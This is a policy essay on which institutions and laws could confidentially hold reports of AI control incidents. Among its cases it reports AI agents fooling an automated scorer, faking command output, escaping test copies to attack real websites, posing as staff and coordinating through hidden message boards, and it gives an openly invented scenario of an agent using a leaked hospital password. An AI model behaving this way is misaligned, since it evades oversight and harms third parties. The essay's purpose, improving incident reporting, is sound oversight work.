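After the accident at Three Mile Island, the owners of American nuclear plants set up their own insurer as well as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Wikipedia's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited* dates the insurer, known as NEIL, to 1980. NEIL is a mutual, meaning its customers own it. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), the ratings agency AM Best found that NEIL provides essentially all property insurance for the country's nuclear utilities.

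Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) set a one-year premium of $4.785 million for a plant in Texas. If accidents anywhere drained the mutual's funds, the mutual could demand up to $47.85 million more from the plant, ten times the premium, as a "retrospective premium adjustment". Because each owner could lose money through another owner's carelessness, it had a reason to care about safety at plants it did not run.

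The institute's review scores can affect what NEIL charges. An owner gains little by hiding a mistake that the visiting inspectors will probably find, and a voluntary report need not affect the price. An AI insurer would need similar inspectors before it could safely leave its customers' reports out of its pricing.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that frontier AI companies insure one another against catastrophes through a mutual, and calls NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual, critical to that industry's self-regulation. Trout also favours a specialised insurer for a few major developers, ideally a mutual. He thinks such an insurer is unlikely to form unless the law requires developers to buy cover for catastrophes. He would not let a developer meet that requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because the money would never leave the company.

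A mutual owned by AI developers would have some trouble spreading risk. If it had four equal members, a $10 billion accident would cost each of them $2.5 billion, including the one that caused it. Keeping the details confidential would be even harder. The other members would want to know what had happened when they were asked to pay their share, and they compete with the company that had the accident. Claims staff would have to withhold the details from executives whose companies owned the mutual, just when those executives had the strongest reason to ask.

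Changing liability law could make it less risky for developers to report candidly. In his earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argues that developers alone should be strictly liable for the worst AI accidents, up to a cap. Under strict liability, a victim need not prove that the developer was careless, so a report admitting carelessness would do less damage in court. But most near misses would point to smaller accidents, to which ordinary negligence law would still apply.

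### Why cyber investigators stopped writing reports

When a company with cyber insurance discovers a break-in, it usually calls a hotline that its insurer provides. For *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) studied what happens next by interviewing 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people from insurers. They also used insurers' websites to list the law firms and investigators that 24 insurers recommended in 2020, and repeated the exercise in 2022. At an online workshop, they presented twelve claims about how the business works and dropped one after participants disputed it.

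A law firm typically answers the hotline and often also hires the technical investigators, so the victim's lawyers can argue that the findings are confidential legal advice. Insurers recommend only a few of these firms. Four law firms accounted for 38% of the relationships with insurers, and one of them worked with 80% of the insurers in the survey.

Most of the lawyers discouraged formal reports or written advice on repairs, because someone suing the company might obtain them. One said about 75% of cases produced a written report before a court ruling about a breach at the bank Capital One, and at least 75% did not afterwards. An investigator described a long argument over whether a report could state that "the server was vulnerable". *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) likewise traces the lawyers' dominant role partly to their supposed ability to keep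 findings confidential.

Insurers pay for the investigation, so they can insist on written reports, but most accepted the lawyers' approach as in their own interest. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. A minority of underwriters objected strongly that this kept insurers from learning which security measures work. Woods and Böhme note in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* that researchers had expected insurers to reward better security, but insurers did not know which measures reduced losses, and too many of them were competing to sell cover. The shortage of forensic reports helps to explain why insurers did not meet that expectation.

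The study describes what lawyers in the United States advise, but does not measure whether their advice leads to more break-ins. Many of the people interviewed also had an interest in defending their profession. Some lawyers argued that companies could learn just as well from an oral briefing. That may be true of the company that suffered the break-in, but other companies cannot attend the briefing, and nobody can count oral reports years later.

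An AI incident would involve similar incentives, since the insurer, the developer and the lawyers would all save money if a victim had no clear account of what went wrong. Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers start by asking for written findings on minor incidents that are unlikely to end in court. Near misses fit that description well. They also suggest new legal protection for such findings, combined with a duty to record and share certain evidence.

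Some insurers may now be learning more. Woods has since joined the cyber insurer Coalition, where he can compare applications, claims and forensic findings, according to Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on the attorney-client privilege tactic shaping every IR investigation*. An insurer with that access could find patterns, but it would have commercial reasons not to share the best ones.

### Who insures AI developers?

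OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which is based on Financial Times reporting. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself, and Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement.

Developers also hold the ordinary policies that technology companies buy. Trout writes that these probably cover many small AI accidents but almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Larger cover for AI is hard to find. Munich Re sells a policy against errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet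 Earth". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Anthropic described the same shortage when it filed for its stock market listing. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Large insurers have been preparing to stop covering some AI risks. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude them. A managing director at the broker Aon said insurers could handle a single loss of $400 million, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one AI provider's error. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

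In January 2026 a standard form became available that excludes generative AI from a business's general liability policy, including injury and property damage, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and few policies contained one at that point. Some of the new policies written specifically for AI are also limited, for example to a named model used for a stated purpose, which would probably leave out an agent that escapes its test environment.

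The largest developers can afford to do without much of this cover. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi put Anthropic's money on hand at about $131 billion, more than 2,600 times the limit of Munich Re's policy, and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would take in the $4.5 million premium increase from the worked example in a little over half an hour. Neither the threat of a higher premium nor the promise of a discount would have much effect on its decision to report, though the same sums could matter a great deal to a small developer.

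An insurer is badly placed to collect reports from the companies that probably have the most important near misses, because it covers only a small part of their risk and they can easily stop buying its coverage.

### Three ways to involve insurers

A commercial insurer, or a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, could hold the reports. Insurers could instead fund a separate research body, as American car insurers do with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings.

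| Test | Commercial insurer | Mutual owned by developers | Research body financed by insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust from rival firms | Weak unless it gives up using reports in prices and claims | Weak, because competitors own it | Better, if insurers cannot read the files |
| Trust from the public | Weak, because it saves money when victims do not claim | Weak, because the developers own it | Fair, if it can publish without approval |
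| Source of funding | Many customers, few of them frontier developers | A handful of developers | Several insurers, once enough of them sell AI cover |
| Exposure to capture | Shareholders and large customers | Developers' executives | Insurers that want data for pricing |
| Distance from enforcement | Cannot fine, but can refuse a claim | The same | Has no claims to refuse |

The research body is the best option because it sells no policies and pays no claims. The highway institute shows that such a body can criticise an industry. In 2012 it introduced a crash test in which only a small part of the car's front hits a barrier. Most of the first luxury cars tested did badly, and carmakers strengthened later models. But the institute can buy a car and crash it, so it does not need carmakers to admit anything. An AI research body could test released models in the same way, but it would still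 need developers to tell it about failures in unreleased ones. Car insurers can also fund the institute from the premiums of well over a hundred million drivers, while the few insurers that specialise in AI could not yet finance much research.

Insurers could help a separate steward without reading its files. The steward could give a developer a dated receipt for each report, as NASA does for pilots, and an insurer could offer a discount to customers that had a working channel to the steward. The discount should not depend on the number of receipts. Events that might lead to a claim would still go to the insurer as usual. The policy would also have to bar the insurer from asking for the steward's reports at renewal, since such a request would expose the developer to all the costs in the example's first column.

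## Could a university consortium or a new charity hold the reports?

Universities and charities do not fine AI developers, sell rival models or pay insurance claims, so they avoid the conflicts that weaken several other candidates. Their weaknesses are funding and legal protection. A university depends on grants, and it rewards its staff for publishing. A new charity would need donors, and some of the largest donors to AI safety have owned shares in AI companies. Universities and charities have both run confidential reporting schemes in other industries, and in August 2026 staff from two AI non-profits studied an incident from inside OpenAI.

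### What a university could offer

Universities already keep sensitive data for one another. The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research, based at the University of Michigan, stores survey data for more than 800 member institutions, which pay yearly fees. Researchers who want the most sensitive files must apply, sign an agreement and sometimes work in a secure room. An AI consortium could work similarly, with one university holding the original reports and the others sharing the cost and supplying experts.

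The host should keep the original reports and show the partner universities only edited versions, because there are only eight leading developers and a reader might work out which one a report came from. Each university that held a copy of the originals could also be subpoenaed for it.

A university has people who can understand a transcript of an AI agent's escape, but many soon leave. Doctoral students typically stay five or six years and junior researchers two or three, and AI companies hire many of them. Someone who spent 2026 reading reports of OpenAI's near misses could be working for Google in 2027. The host university could employ permanent analysts, but universities mostly promote academics for what they publish, and the most interesting reports would have to stay confidential.

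Universities also depend heavily on government money. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's federal grants in a dispute over how the university was run. A judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September, but researchers had already gone months without the money. A steward at Harvard could have lost its funding over a dispute unrelated to AI.

Funding from AI developers poses a different risk. In March 2025, OpenAI offered a group of 15 research institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford, $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models. Any consortium of leading universities would probably include some that take such support, and some professors advise AI companies or work for them part-time. Anthropic or Google might reasonably ask which people reading their reports had OpenAI grants.

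Keeping reports secret would also conflict with how universities work. Journals and public funders increasingly expect researchers to share their data, and many American universities don't allow secret research on campus. US export rules largely exempt research that a university intends to publish. An unpublished account of how an agent broke out of a secure system might not qualify, so the university might have to bar some foreign students and staff from seeing it.

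### The rail scheme that outgrew Strathclyde

In 1996 the train company ScotRail asked psychologists at the University of Strathclyde to set up a reporting scheme for its staff, called the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS). A driver who had made a mistake or seen a hazard could report it to the university. Researchers there would interview the driver and pass the lesson to the company without naming the driver. Other railway companies in Scotland soon joined.

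On 5 October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. The railway knew about those near misses and had not fixed the signal, so a reporting scheme might not have prevented the crash. But the government wanted every main-line railway company to join CIRAS, which became a national scheme in 2000.

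CIRAS seems to have left Strathclyde because it outgrew a research department. A national service needed interviewers around the country, an always-staffed telephone line, and steady subscriptions from dozens of companies, which psychology departments do not usually manage. There is no public sign that a breach of confidence caused the move. A separate trust oversaw the national scheme at first, and CIRAS later moved to the Rail Safety and Standards Board, which the rail industry funds.

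Today CIRAS asks the company concerned to respond to each report and passes the response to the person who reported the problem. An AI steward could do the same. If an OpenAI engineer had reported the agents' message board in May, the steward could have asked the company's senior managers for a written answer, and they would have had to find out what the board meant.

CIRAS suggests that a university is a good place to try out a scheme for a few years. Strathclyde's researchers had no stake in the railway and could experiment with forms and interviews before a whole industry depended on them. The organizers of an AI pilot would need to decide in advance who would take the files when it ended, since a developer that trusted a university might not trust an industry-funded successor.

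### What a promise was worth in Boston

In 2001 Boston College, a university in Massachusetts, began an oral history of the conflict in Northern Ireland. Interviewers recorded dozens of former paramilitary members, some of whom described serious crimes. The interviewers promised that nobody would hear a recording until the speaker had died or agreed to its release.

The college's contract with the project's director, the journalist Ed Moloney, guaranteed these terms only "to the extent American law allows". The forms the interviewees signed did not include that limit.

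In 2010 Moloney published a book that drew on interviews with Brendan Hughes, a former IRA commander who had died two years earlier. The book, along with press stories about another interviewee, Dolours Price, suggested that the college held evidence about Jean McConville, a mother of ten whom the IRA abducted and murdered in 1972. In 2011 American prosecutors, acting for the British authorities under a treaty, obtained subpoenas for the recordings.

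A judge ordered the college to comply. The college did not appeal against his first ruling, so Moloney and one of the interviewers challenged it themselves and lost. The college did appeal against a later order to hand over 85 interviews, and in 2013 a higher court reduced the number to 11. Police in Northern Ireland used the material and questioned the republican politician Gerry Adams for four days in 2014, then released him without charge. In 2019 a judge refused to admit recordings as evidence against the former republican Ivor Bell, and the case against him failed.

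The promise therefore kept most of the archive from the police, but not the interviews they most wanted. A murder inquiry is an unusually strong reason to open an archive, and a prosecutor would rarely want a report about an agent that failed to escape a test. A prosecutor would be more likely to want a report about a break-in at a hospital, and people suing the developer might want it too.

Boston College also had to keep the recordings because the project's purpose was to preserve them. NASA, by contrast, returns the part of a report that identifies the pilot and keeps no copy. An AI steward could likewise remove an engineer's name early, but the technical details would still identify the company. Before anyone asked for the file, the steward would have to decide how long it needed those details.

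Given the college's choice about the first appeal, a developer might also ask whether the university would pay lawyers for years to protect someone else's report. Its trustees might decide that the fight was bad for the university. A body that exists only to keep such reports would have a stronger reason to resist, though it might have much less money.

### A charity for pilots and sailors

Britain's equivalent of NASA's aviation reporting system is a charity. The Confidential Human-factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) began in 1982 at a Royal Air Force medical institute and took reports from civilian pilots. In 1996 it became an independent charitable trust, legally a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders and cannot pay out profits. Its trustees have a legal duty to pursue its charitable purpose, safety, even when a funder would prefer something else. CHIRP added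 a maritime scheme in 2003.

CHIRP's staff contact the reporter and remove identifying details. They approach the airline, shipping company or regulator only if the reporter agrees. Advisory boards of people from the industry then discuss the anonymous version and suggest what to do. CHIRP cannot fine anyone or waive a penalty, and a pilot who has a legal duty to report an event to the regulator must still do so.

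| | Aviation scheme | Maritime scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Main funding | The Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates British aviation | Charitable foundations and maritime bodies, including Trinity House, which runs lighthouses, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation |
| Reports in a typical recent year | From several hundred to about a thousand | Far fewer |
| Main funding risk | One payer could withdraw most of the money | Staff must keep persuading several donors |

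CHIRP's aviation scheme has the same weakness as NASA's because the regulator pays for it. Its maritime scheme depends less on any one funder, but foundations usually make grants for only a few years at a time. CHIRP has still operated for decades, so a small charity can evidently keep the trust of people who might lose their licences, even without the waiver that NASA's reporters get.

A workload like CHIRP's would suit an AI steward better than one like NASA's. A thousand reports a year is about 20 a week, which a few experienced people can read properly. But CHIRP, like NASA, mostly hears from individuals, so its record is little guide to whether a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would send a charity an account of its own failure. The CVE Foundation has also found how hard it is for a new charity to take over a service that another body already runs.

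### Databases that depend on the news

The AI Incident Database, the best-known non-profit project in this field, collects only information that is already public. It began at the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies founded, and now belongs to a separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors check each submission before publishing it.

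Its definition includes "near harm" events, as Sidhu and colleagues note, so a near miss can qualify, but somebody outside the company has to learn of it first. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 292* describes Apple's self-driving cars bumping into kerbs and drifting out of their lanes on public streets near the company's headquarters, where outsiders could see them. When an agent tries to get into a restricted system inside a company's test environment, nobody outside the company is there to see it.

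Agarwal and Nene counted 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. Four named people had submitted about half of them, and anonymous contributors another 15%. Newspapers and technology sites supplied many of the underlying reports, led by the Guardian with 143. Among companies that deployed AI systems, Tesla had the most incidents, with 39, and OpenAI had 20. These counts are old, and they probably depend as much on which companies journalists were following as on which had the most failures.

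Other collections have similar limits. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", and the OECD's monitor gathers news stories automatically.

A great advantage of these collections is that they hold no secrets that could be subpoenaed. The AI Incident Database also lets anyone download a weekly copy, so its records could survive if the organisation closed. A steward could publish its anonymous summaries there. But the organisation has no experience of guarding confidential reports, and taking on that job might confuse people who now trust it to publish what they send.

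The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit based in Germany, helps employees of AI companies put questions to outside experts without handing over confidential documents. That protects the employee, but answering one employee's question does not warn other developers. METR came somewhat closer to acting as a steward when companies gave it two cases anonymously for its list of agent incidents. Two cases is very few, but they show that some companies will confide in a charity.

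### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. Two METR staff members did the work with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

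The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer for their hacking test worked so that they could fool it. Some had also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. They found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked the output of a command, though only as small experiments.

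OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. What they could see changed a great deal each time.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How complete they were |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | The investigators could not tell |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | They could trace only 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack to an agent in the set |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to an exact action, and thought six more came from agents in the set |

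OpenAI had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The selection may have been honest, but it contained a minority of the relevant activity. When OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, it put that share at roughly 30%. A steward that relied on whatever a developer attached to its report could easily miss most of an incident in the same way. The steward could copy OpenAI's test, which takes little effort, by sampling messages at random and looking for their authors.

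After the investigators noted the gap in their second draft, OpenAI supplied nearly everything. It may have helped that the investigators could publish a report calling the company's data incomplete, although Wijk and colleagues credit OpenAI with being forthcoming. OpenAI had no obligation to invite the investigators back.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. These limits excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's systems, and whether they had hacked anyone unconnected with the attack. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or repair plans. They also could not run the main model involved, which the company said it had deactivated and encrypted.

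The period that METR was allowed to examine began after an incident in mid-June. The Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how separate researchers discovered 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed only to read the internet, but had found a way to write on it and were sharing answers. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident. Outsiders could find the posts because the wiki was public, but they had no such access to the company's own servers.

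The investigators could describe the general terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not public. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had contained more than 100. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and they made some changes. In return, they put a statement at the top of the report telling readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and they wrote that it had not. A steward could attach the same kind of statement to its yearly summary, so readers would know whether a gap mattered without learning what was removed.

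METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Nobody could read over a thousand enormous transcripts in six days, so the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The investigators spot-checked its work but admitted they would have struggled to tell if it had misled them. At the same price, a charity examining ten incidents of this size a year would need $4 million of computing, probably several times CHIRP's whole budget. Most near misses would involve far less material, but the charity would still need its own money for computing if it wanted to choose which company's model read the files.

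The investigators write in a footnote that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced their judgement while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their conclusions. A steward that depends on voluntary reports would face this pressure every time it wrote about a company, while METR faced it over one report.

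Redwood's part in the work is an encouraging sign that rival companies could trust the same outside group. Its chief scientist had earlier led research with Anthropic, yet OpenAI still let him read transcripts of an unreleased model. But he read them on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI controlled what he took away. Sending the same transcripts to a charity's computers would require much more trust.

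OpenAI has since gone a little further. In early December, the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #197* that the company would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for longer periods. These evaluators might notice near misses that staff had dismissed, but any whose access depends on the company would have the same problem as METR.

### Two accounts of one failed experiment

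In October 2026 a test by Trajectory Labs, a small public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose), went wrong and left two organisations with evidence. The company wanted to see what AI agents would do with an impossible task, so it told them to find the official answers to ten non-existent problems in FrontierMath, a difficult maths test developed by the research non-profit Epoch AI, and never to give up.

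On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website. Epoch's staff noticed and set up a "hotline" where the agents could write to them, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, sometimes posing as Epoch employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had planted. Trajectory found the activity by reading its transcripts and told Epoch the next morning, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

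The two organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents worked out that they were using a copy, found the real site's address and went back to it. Trajectory blocked that address, and an agent found another. Epoch then agreed to further tests with internet access, starting on 26 October. Trajectory suspended all its safety testing on 2 November.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) covers three October events and states that the agents reached no private data. Trajectory published its own account the same day and identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch had not independently confirmed this. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, Google also knew about the incident, but it was unclear whether the company had improved its protections.

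In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) praises both organisations for publishing when they had no legal duty to. Trajectory even disclosed that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testing companies get informed consent before a test, monitor the agents during it and report fully afterwards. Neely concedes that both had reputations to protect, but argues that each behaved well because it knew the other would publish.

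That pressure works only when another party is involved. Epoch had its server records and Trajectory had its transcripts, so neither could easily give a false account. When a near miss happens inside one company's systems, no one else has a record of it, so a steward would have to take the company's word or ask for evidence, as METR did.

The agents in Trajectory's test also built a message board in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI's agents had done much the same in July, and METR and Redwood had explained the method in detail in August. Trajectory may not have known about it or may have thought its own setup was different, but either way, publication did not stop the same method from working there two months later. A steward could have sent testing companies a short warning and asked each to confirm that it had checked its package store, which a long public report cannot do.

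A non-profit that tests agents will sometimes have to report itself. METR's list of agent incidents includes 18 from its own evaluations, and Trajectory caused the incident it reported. If such an organisation also held the archive, it could delay or soften the reports about its own mistakes. Testing groups would be better as reporters and advisers than as holders of the archive.

### Donors with shares in the developers

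A charity that refuses developers' money will probably turn to philanthropists, and several of the main ones have ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds many AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest funders of AI safety research. He also invested early in Anthropic and later moved at least part of his stake into a non-profit vehicle. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

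The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a great deal of money to give away, held about 26% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025. A consortium or charity that took a grant from the foundation would have a funder whose wealth depends on OpenAI's value.

These ties don't show that any donor has softened a safety group's findings. Many of the donors gave to AI safety long before their shares were worth much, and some invested because they hoped to make a developer more careful. But their incentives could still conflict. Suppose a donor provides $2 million of a steward's $5 million annual budget and owns $500 million of shares in a developer. If a critical summary lowered the share price by 1%, the donor would lose $5 million, two and a half times the yearly gift. Staff who know where their salaries come from may choose milder words without being asked. A competitor would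 also fear that the steward would be harder on companies in which the donor had no shares.

More of this money is coming. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's stock market listing in November made it easier for staff to turn shares into donations. Unless donors sell their shares first and give cash, the charity becomes a part-owner of a developer whose failures it is supposed to judge.

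Secret funding would do more damage than a disclosed tie. OpenAI paid Epoch to create FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but their agreement barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Some mathematicians who had written problems did not know OpenAI was paying. Epoch later admitted that it should have insisted on being more open. Many people doubted the result, although there is no evidence that OpenAI cheated. American charities must publish a yearly financial return, but most may leave out their donors' names, so the public could not spot such a conflict unless the steward disclosed it.

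Staff have conflicts of interest too. Some of the experts a steward needs have worked at a developer and also hold its shares or live with someone who does. If a steward hired such experts without restriction, everyone available to read Anthropic's reports might have either money in Anthropic or friends at OpenAI.

### The scientists' international registry

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a registry of significant security incidents. The signatories, who included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and wanted the registry to become public eventually, CNA reported.

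An international body could avoid some of the problems of a university or charity. No single government or donor would have to control its budget, and Chinese developers might find it easier to deal with than an American institution. Governments could also protect its files by treaty. The United Nations' archives, for instance, are inviolable under a 1946 convention, a much stronger protection than Boston College could offer.

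But the scientists' registry has a different purpose from a steward's archive. It would record significant incidents, and the first messages between OpenAI's agents in May did not look significant to the company's incident responders. The same body would also write the containment standards, so, as with a self-regulator, a developer that reported an escape might be admitting that it had broken the rules.

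The word "eventually" needs to be replaced with a specific date. If the registry opened after six months, other developers would learn quickly, but a company might still be selling the model involved. After five years, the technical details would be nearly useless to competitors and to most engineers trying to prevent the next failure. Companies would need to know the date before reporting, since the Belfast interviewees had relied on a promise about timing that others could not keep.

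Nuclear power has separate channels for these two purposes. Countries exchange detailed reports of events at power plants through a restricted system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which periodically publish the general lessons. A public scale from 0 to 7 shows how serious an event was. AI could also have two channels, with near misses going to a confidential steward and grave incidents to the scientists' registry.

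Governments have not agreed to create an international registry. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Even if he is right, engineers at other companies still need to hear about those failures. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters a few days before the letter that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. A charity could start taking reports while diplomats debate the registry, provided the first developers to take part agree in writing which reports, if any, an international body could later receive.

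## What law would keep the reports from regulators, litigants and the press?

An agreement between a developer and a steward binds only those two. A journalist, a plaintiff, a prosecutor, a regulator, a legislative committee or a rival company could still try to get an incident report, and their chances depend largely on who holds it. As of early December 2026, no American law protected reports of AI control incidents from all six. Hospitals have something close to that protection when they report medical errors.

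### An invented report from Larkfield

Suppose that in March 2027 a fictional developer, Larkfield, tells an agent to practise booking appointments on a copy of a hospital's website. The copy fails to load. The agent looks up the real site, finds a staff password left in its test files, and tries to log in. A network filter blocks the attempt, so nobody outside the company notices or is harmed.

Larkfield sends a steward a three-page report. It describes what the agent did and names the model, which the company plans to release in July. It also says that ten days earlier an engineer had asked her manager to remove the password, and that the manager let the tests continue.

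In September the released model breaks into another hospital's records, and the patients sue. Their lawyers want the March report because it suggests that Larkfield knew its model might do this.

Larkfield also has the test logs and the engineer's email to her manager. The patients can demand both from the company, whatever the steward does. The remaining legal question is who can get the report.

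### The journalist's request

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, so it would cover incident reports held by CAISSI. CAISSI could withhold them under an exemption for confidential commercial information. Until 2019, many courts allowed this only if release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm.

The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop took in food stamps. The court ruled against the newspaper, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is essential, so CAISSI should give one in writing.

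The exemption would probably cover the model's name and the design of the test. A journalist could argue that the engineer's warning was about safety and had little to do with commerce. Larkfield would normally get notice before the agency released anything and could sue to block the release, but it would have to decide whether to report before knowing the outcome.

A second, more predictable exemption covers records that another statute specifically requires an agency to withhold. Any such statute passed since late 2009 must cite the exemption by number. A 1996 law provides this protection for safety information that airlines voluntarily give the FAA, but no equivalent exists for AI.

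Neither exemption would let CAISSI refuse a request from the White House. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials say CAISSI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an insurer or a charity. It may cover a report held by a federally funded centre, because the report could become a government record if the sponsoring agency obtained a copy. A public university may have to answer requests under its state's open-records law. The UK AI Security Institute would fall under Britain's freedom-of-information law, which exempts information that someone else supplied in confidence.

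### What a contract can do against a subpoena

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. The patients could serve one on a private steward even though they are suing only Larkfield. Even a strict confidentiality agreement would not excuse the steward from obeying, as the Belfast interviewees discovered. A judge can limit the demand if it covers trade secrets, or let only the lawyers see the report.

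The contract would still be worth having because it could require the steward to tell Larkfield about a subpoena at once, contest it, and delete identifying details on a fixed schedule. The schedule has to be in place before anyone expects an investigation, since destroying a document to keep it from an expected investigation can be a crime.

Universities have sometimes done better in court. In 1998 Microsoft wanted two business professors' interviews with staff at its rival Netscape for its defence against the government's monopoly case. A federal appeals court refused to order their release, partly because the professors had promised confidentiality and partly because Microsoft could question Netscape's staff itself. A charity that publishes research could make the same argument. However, judges decide such disputes case by case, and they might be more sympathetic to patients harmed by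 a hospital break-in than the court was to Microsoft.

A company usually loses legal privilege over material it shares with an outsider. The telecoms company Qwest gave federal investigators more than 220,000 pages of privileged material under confidentiality agreements. In 2006 an appeals court held that Qwest had given up the privilege, so shareholders who were suing it could have the documents too. Larkfield would run the same risk if its lawyers directed the investigation to bring the report under privilege, as lawyers often do after a cyber break-in, and their analysis was then sent to a steward.

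Private litigants have a harder time getting documents from a federal agency. Its rules generally let it refuse to produce them for a lawsuit to which it is not a party, and the patients would have to challenge the refusal. Americans who wanted a file from the British institute would usually need help from the British government or courts.

Prosecutors and regulators have more powerful tools. A grand jury can subpoena any American steward, and the FTC can issue its own demands when it investigates a company. Federal employees commit a crime if they leak business secrets without authority, but that law does not stop CAISI from giving prosecutors a file when it has the authority to do so. According to Bracewell, the Justice Department's AI task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI case.

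A congressional committee can subpoena both private bodies and agencies, and it can publish what it receives. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. These powers could matter soon because the official designing the government's AI reporting system works at the Pentagon. Democrats were about to take control of both chambers and had promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

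### Three laws that protect shared information

Congress has passed several laws to encourage organisations to share sensitive information. Three of them could serve as models for AI.

| Law | What it protects | From whom | Main exceptions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Safety Act (2005) | Analyses of medical errors that health providers prepare for a listed safety organisation | Plaintiffs, regulators, disciplinary bodies and the press | Evidence of a crime that prosecutors cannot reasonably get elsewhere; original medical records | In force, with no expiry date |
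| Critical Infrastructure Information Act (2002) | Security information that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security | The press, and anyone who would use it directly in a civil lawsuit | Criminal investigations; Congress; facts obtained independently | In force, with no expiry date |
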